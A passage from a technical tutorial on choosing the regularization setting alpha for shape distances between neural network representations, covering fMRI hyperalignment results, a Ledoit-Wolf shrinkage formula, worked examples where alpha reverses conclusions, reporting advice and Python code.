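Predicting one network's activations from another's gives a score in fixed units. The brain-imaging package fmralign includes a ridge regression that predicts one brain scan from another, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation from five values between 0.1 and 1,000. Choosing the penalty separately for each pair is fine for prediction, but choosing alpha that way could break the triangle inequality. Prediction error also weights each direction by its variance, so using it as the score means deciding in advance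 how much low-variance directions should matter.

For a large collection of networks, it may be better to score alpha by how well the distances predict some property of networks left out of the fit. Williams and colleagues did something close to this at alpha = 1. They represented each of their 2,000 image classifiers as a point in Euclidean space, with distances between points approximating the shape distances. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good approximation. Regression models using these coordinates predicted the classifiers' test accuracy moderately well, even when the distances came from the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

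One could repeat that analysis at several values of alpha and keep the value with the lowest prediction error. This assumes that networks with similar accuracy should be close together, which may be wrong if they reach that accuracy in different ways. The final prediction error has to be measured on networks that weren't used to choose alpha, or it will be too low.

### Regularized hyperalignment of brain scans

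The closest precedent for choosing alpha by a held-out task comes from the hyperalignment of brain scans, where a classifier is trained on some people's aligned scans and tested on identifying what other people are looking at. Two 2012 papers from the same research group varied the amount of whitening and reached different conclusions.

In *Regularized hyperalignment of multi-set fMRI data*, Xu, Lorbert and colleagues (2012) found that settings between Procrustes alignment and CCA improved classification across people. In *Alignment and supervised learning with functional neuroimaging data*, Lorbert (2012) also describes the regularized method as an improvement on plain hyperalignment, which uses only rotations.

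Lorbert and Ramadge used scans of ten people who had watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They fitted the alignment to 400 consecutive time points from the film. In a separate session, the same people had looked at pictures from seven classes: female faces, male faces, monkeys, houses, chairs, shoes and dogs. Each person saw every class once in each of eight runs, which gave 560 labelled examples. Random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

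The table shows the accuracy across people at alpha = 1, using a linear kernel, which makes the method ordinary hyperalignment.

| Brain area | Voxels per hemisphere | Anatomical alignment only | With hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral temporal cortex | 2,997 | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Entire cortex | 133,590 | 34.6% | 36.3% |

In the ventral temporal cortex, hyperalignment even beat classifiers trained and tested on the same person, which were right 42.7 percent of the time. Lorbert and Ramadge then varied alpha from nearly 0 to 1 under the ridge rule, using a linear kernel and three nonlinear kernels, which align nonlinear functions of the activity. For all four, alpha = 1 gave close to the highest accuracy.

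The two results may not conflict. "Close to the highest" allows for a slightly better intermediate setting, and 560 examples are too few to detect a small gain. If the examples were independent, an accuracy of 49 percent would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The amount of data is another possible explanation. The project report to its funder, the National Science Foundation, describes regularization as a significant benefit for small datasets. But Lorbert and Ramadge also had little data relative to the number of voxels. With 400 time points and 2,997 voxels, full whitening can align any two people's film data perfectly, even if their brains have nothing in common. Partial whitening would have a better chance of helping in an experiment with fewer voxels per time point.

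Units may matter even more. If each voxel's activity has a variance of 1 over the 400 time points, the average nonzero eigenvalue of X'X is about 3,000. At alpha = 0.5, the constant in the ridge rule is only 1, so an average direction is almost fully whitened. Whitening it halfway would require an alpha of about 0.9997. An evenly spaced sweep of alpha would therefore jump from nearly full whitening to none.

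With those units, an intermediate alpha would also do badly on the pictures. At alpha = 0.5, the whitening would magnify directions that were silent during the film about 55 times as much as an average active direction. Any activity in those directions during the picture session would outweigh the rest, and the film data contain no information about how to align that activity.

Units cannot fully explain this, though. The Gaussian kernel, one of the four, gives every time point a similarity of 1 with itself, so the average eigenvalue is 1 in any units. The sweep with that kernel should have covered the middle of the range, but alpha = 1 still did about as well as any other setting.

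*Deep Hyperalignment*, a later paper by Yousefnezhad and Zhang, compared regularized hyperalignment with a plain version computed using a form of CCA, so the baseline was at the whitened end. The regularized version was 1.8 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate on five sets of brain scans. This shows that less whitening than CCA helps, but not that an intermediate alpha beats alpha = 1.

All of these experiments scored an alignment by how well a classifier transferred between people. An alpha that works well for transfer may not give the most useful distances, particularly if the classifier needs only a few high-variance directions.

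### Testing on networks with known answers

A more direct approach is to test alpha on networks when one already knows which should be close. One can retrain a network from several random starts, damage some copies, and look for values of alpha that put the retrained copies closer to the original than the damaged ones. Ding and colleagues' published benchmarks use the same approach, but a test on one's own networks covers the architecture, layer and inputs that matter for the study.

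A small example shows how this can favour an intermediate alpha. Suppose network A has a faint third direction with a singular value of 0.1. In the retrained copy, the day-or-night neuron is three times as active, and an unrelated direction replaces the faint one. The damaged copy is A with its day-or-night neuron silenced. (This requires more than the original four images.)

| Alpha, power rule | A to the retrained copy | A to the damaged copy |
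|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.2° | 35.3° |
| 0.5 | 18.9° | 29.6° |
| 1 | 26.7° | 18.4° |

Both ends put the damaged copy closer. At alpha = 0, the faint direction counts as much as the other two, so replacing it makes a large difference. At alpha = 1, tripling one neuron's activity matters more than silencing it. Only intermediate settings give the right order, and the range depends on the rule:

| Rule, without rescaling | Values of alpha that put the retrained copy closer |
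|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Power | 0.12 to 0.79 |
| Ridge | 0.01 to 0.93 |

The ridge rule has the widest range because even a small alpha keeps the faint direction small.

With real networks, one would use several retrained copies and several degrees of damage, and keep the range of alpha that orders most of them correctly. It is best to pick a value well inside that range and confirm it on copies left out of the search.

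Like Ding and colleagues' seed test, this test assumes that retrained copies are equivalent, which may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. The result also depends on the type of damage. If we had deleted A's faint direction instead of silencing its day-or-night neuron, the retrained copy would not have been closer to A than the damaged copy at any alpha under the power rule. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the faint direction matters, which the test cannot show.

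### Using a shrinkage formula

Statisticians have formulas for how far to adjust a covariance matrix estimated from limited data. The best known is by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, who in 2004 proposed replacing the sample covariance C = X'X/m by

(1 − delta)·C + delta·v·I

where v is the average variance per neuron. If one first scales the network to a mean variance of 1, this is the matrix in the ridge rule, with delta in place of alpha. Their estimate of the best delta is

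delta = (the sum over inputs of ||x x' − C||²) / (m² ||C − v·I||²)

with a maximum of 1. Here x is the column of centred activations for one input. The numerator measures how much the inputs disagree about the covariance, and the denominator measures how far the covariance is from equal variance in all directions. In scikit-learn, `LedoitWolf().fit(X).shrinkage_` returns delta.

For network A, each of the four images contributes 1.125 to the sum, and ||C − v·I||² is 2, so delta is 4.5/32, or 0.14. Network B has the same delta, and using this value as alpha puts the two networks 51.3 degrees apart.

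The formula is quick to compute, needs no labels or extra networks, and preserves the triangle inequality. But it is designed to estimate the covariance as accurately as possible, which is a different problem from choosing alpha. With enough data the sample covariance is already accurate, so delta approaches zero, which means full whitening. If each image appears 100 times, delta falls to 0.0014 and the angle rises to 59.9 degrees, close to the CCA value of 60.

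Using this formula therefore means choosing CCA with some protection against small samples. That is reasonable if CCA is the intended distance, but the formula is not evidence that low-variance directions should count equally. The formula also treats repeated images as new data, as the example shows, and does the same with neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer.

Networks with different covariances also get different values of delta. To give them all the same alpha, one can compute delta for each network and use the median.

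### When alpha decides the answer

These methods can lead to different values of alpha, and sometimes the choice reverses a conclusion. Suppose we want to know which of two networks is more like A. One candidate is B, which matches A only in the cat-or-truck direction. The other is a new network, F, which also has singular values (3, 1). Each of its directions has a correlation of 0.8 with the matching direction of A and none with the other. (This again requires a larger set of images.)

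The cosine for F is 0.8 at every alpha because it averages two correlations of 0.8. The cosine for B equals the first direction's share of the weight, which rises from 0.5 at alpha = 0 to 0.9 at alpha = 1. So F is closer than B to A under CCA, but B is closer under Procrustes distance. The order changes where the second direction has a fifth of the weight.

| Rule | Alpha at which the order changes, original units | After scaling to a mean variance of 1 |
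|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Ridge | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Power | 0.63 | 0.63 |

At alpha = 0.6 in the original units, B is closer under the mixing rule, while F is closer under the ridge and power rules. After scaling, F is closer under the mixing rule and B is closer under the ridge rule. Two researchers could therefore report the same alpha for the same three networks and disagree about which pair is most similar.

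The effective dimensionality after whitening is easier to compare across rules than alpha. In this example, the order changes at an effective dimensionality of 1.47 under every rule, with or without scaling. With more than two directions, the rules would agree only approximately, but the effective dimensionality would still be more informative than alpha alone.

Whether B or F is the better match depends on the purpose of the study. If the study is about how networks recognize objects, B may be better because it matches perfectly on cats and trucks. If it is about everything the networks represent, F may be better because it partly preserves both distinctions. When the purpose doesn't favor either network, the most informative result is the range of alpha over which each one is closer.

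For several values of alpha, the code below prints the distance from a reference network to each candidate and lists the candidates from nearest to farthest. It uses the earlier `partly_whiten` function, which scales each network first.

```python
import numpy as np

def angle(X, Y, alpha, rule):
    P = partly_whiten(X, alpha, rule)
    Q = partly_whiten(Y, alpha, rule)
    t = np.linalg.svd(P.T @ Q, compute_uv=False)
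    c = t.sum() / (np.linalg.norm(P) * np.linalg.norm(Q))
    return np.degrees(np.arccos(np.clip(c, -1, 1)))

for alpha in [0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 1]:
    d = [angle(reference, Y, alpha, "ridge") for Y in candidates]
    print(alpha, np.argsort(d), np.round(d, 1))
```

The values of alpha are closer together near 0 and 1 because the ridge rule depends on alpha/(1 − alpha), and the variances in a wide layer can span many orders of magnitude. When B and F are compared with the reference A, their order changes between alpha = 0.5 and alpha = 0.7. At 0.5 the two angles are 37.4 and 36.9 degrees, close enough that sampling error could reverse the order. Repeating the calculation on different subsets of the inputs shows how stable the order is.

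### What to report

A reader needs the following to reproduce and interpret a regularized shape distance:

- The whitening rule, written as a formula. The word "regularized" is not enough, because netrep's guide calls alpha = 1 "fully regularized", while in the hyperalignment papers alpha = 1 is the plain method.
- Any scaling of the activations, and whether it came before or after PCA or padding.
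- The number of inputs, m, and of neurons, n, for each layer. For a convolutional layer, this includes the number of rows per image.
- The treatment of directions with little or no variance, including any clipping threshold.
- The value of alpha, how it was chosen and on which data, and confirmation that every pair used the same setting.
- Whether the distance is angular or Euclidean, and whether the inputs used for scoring were also used for fitting.
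- The angle after shuffling one network's rows, which shows how much similarity arises by chance.
- The distances over the whole range of alpha, with every change of order that affects a conclusion.
- The software and its version.

The software version matters because errors at intermediate settings can go unnoticed when most people use the default. For example, PyMVPA, a Python package for analysing brain scans, had a hyperalignment bug that produced incorrect transformations whenever alpha was not 1. According to the change log on Safety's *Pymvpa* page, offsets in the last subject's data influenced the transformations, and the developers fixed this in version 2.4.0, in May 2015.

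A simple test can catch errors of this kind. One rotates a network's activations at random, multiplies them all by 10 and adds 5 to every neuron. With the code above, the angle between the original and the altered copy should be zero at every alpha, apart from rounding error:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((X.shape[1], X.shape[1])))
for alpha in [0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1]:
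    print(alpha, angle(X, 10 * X @ Q + 5, alpha, "ridge"))
```
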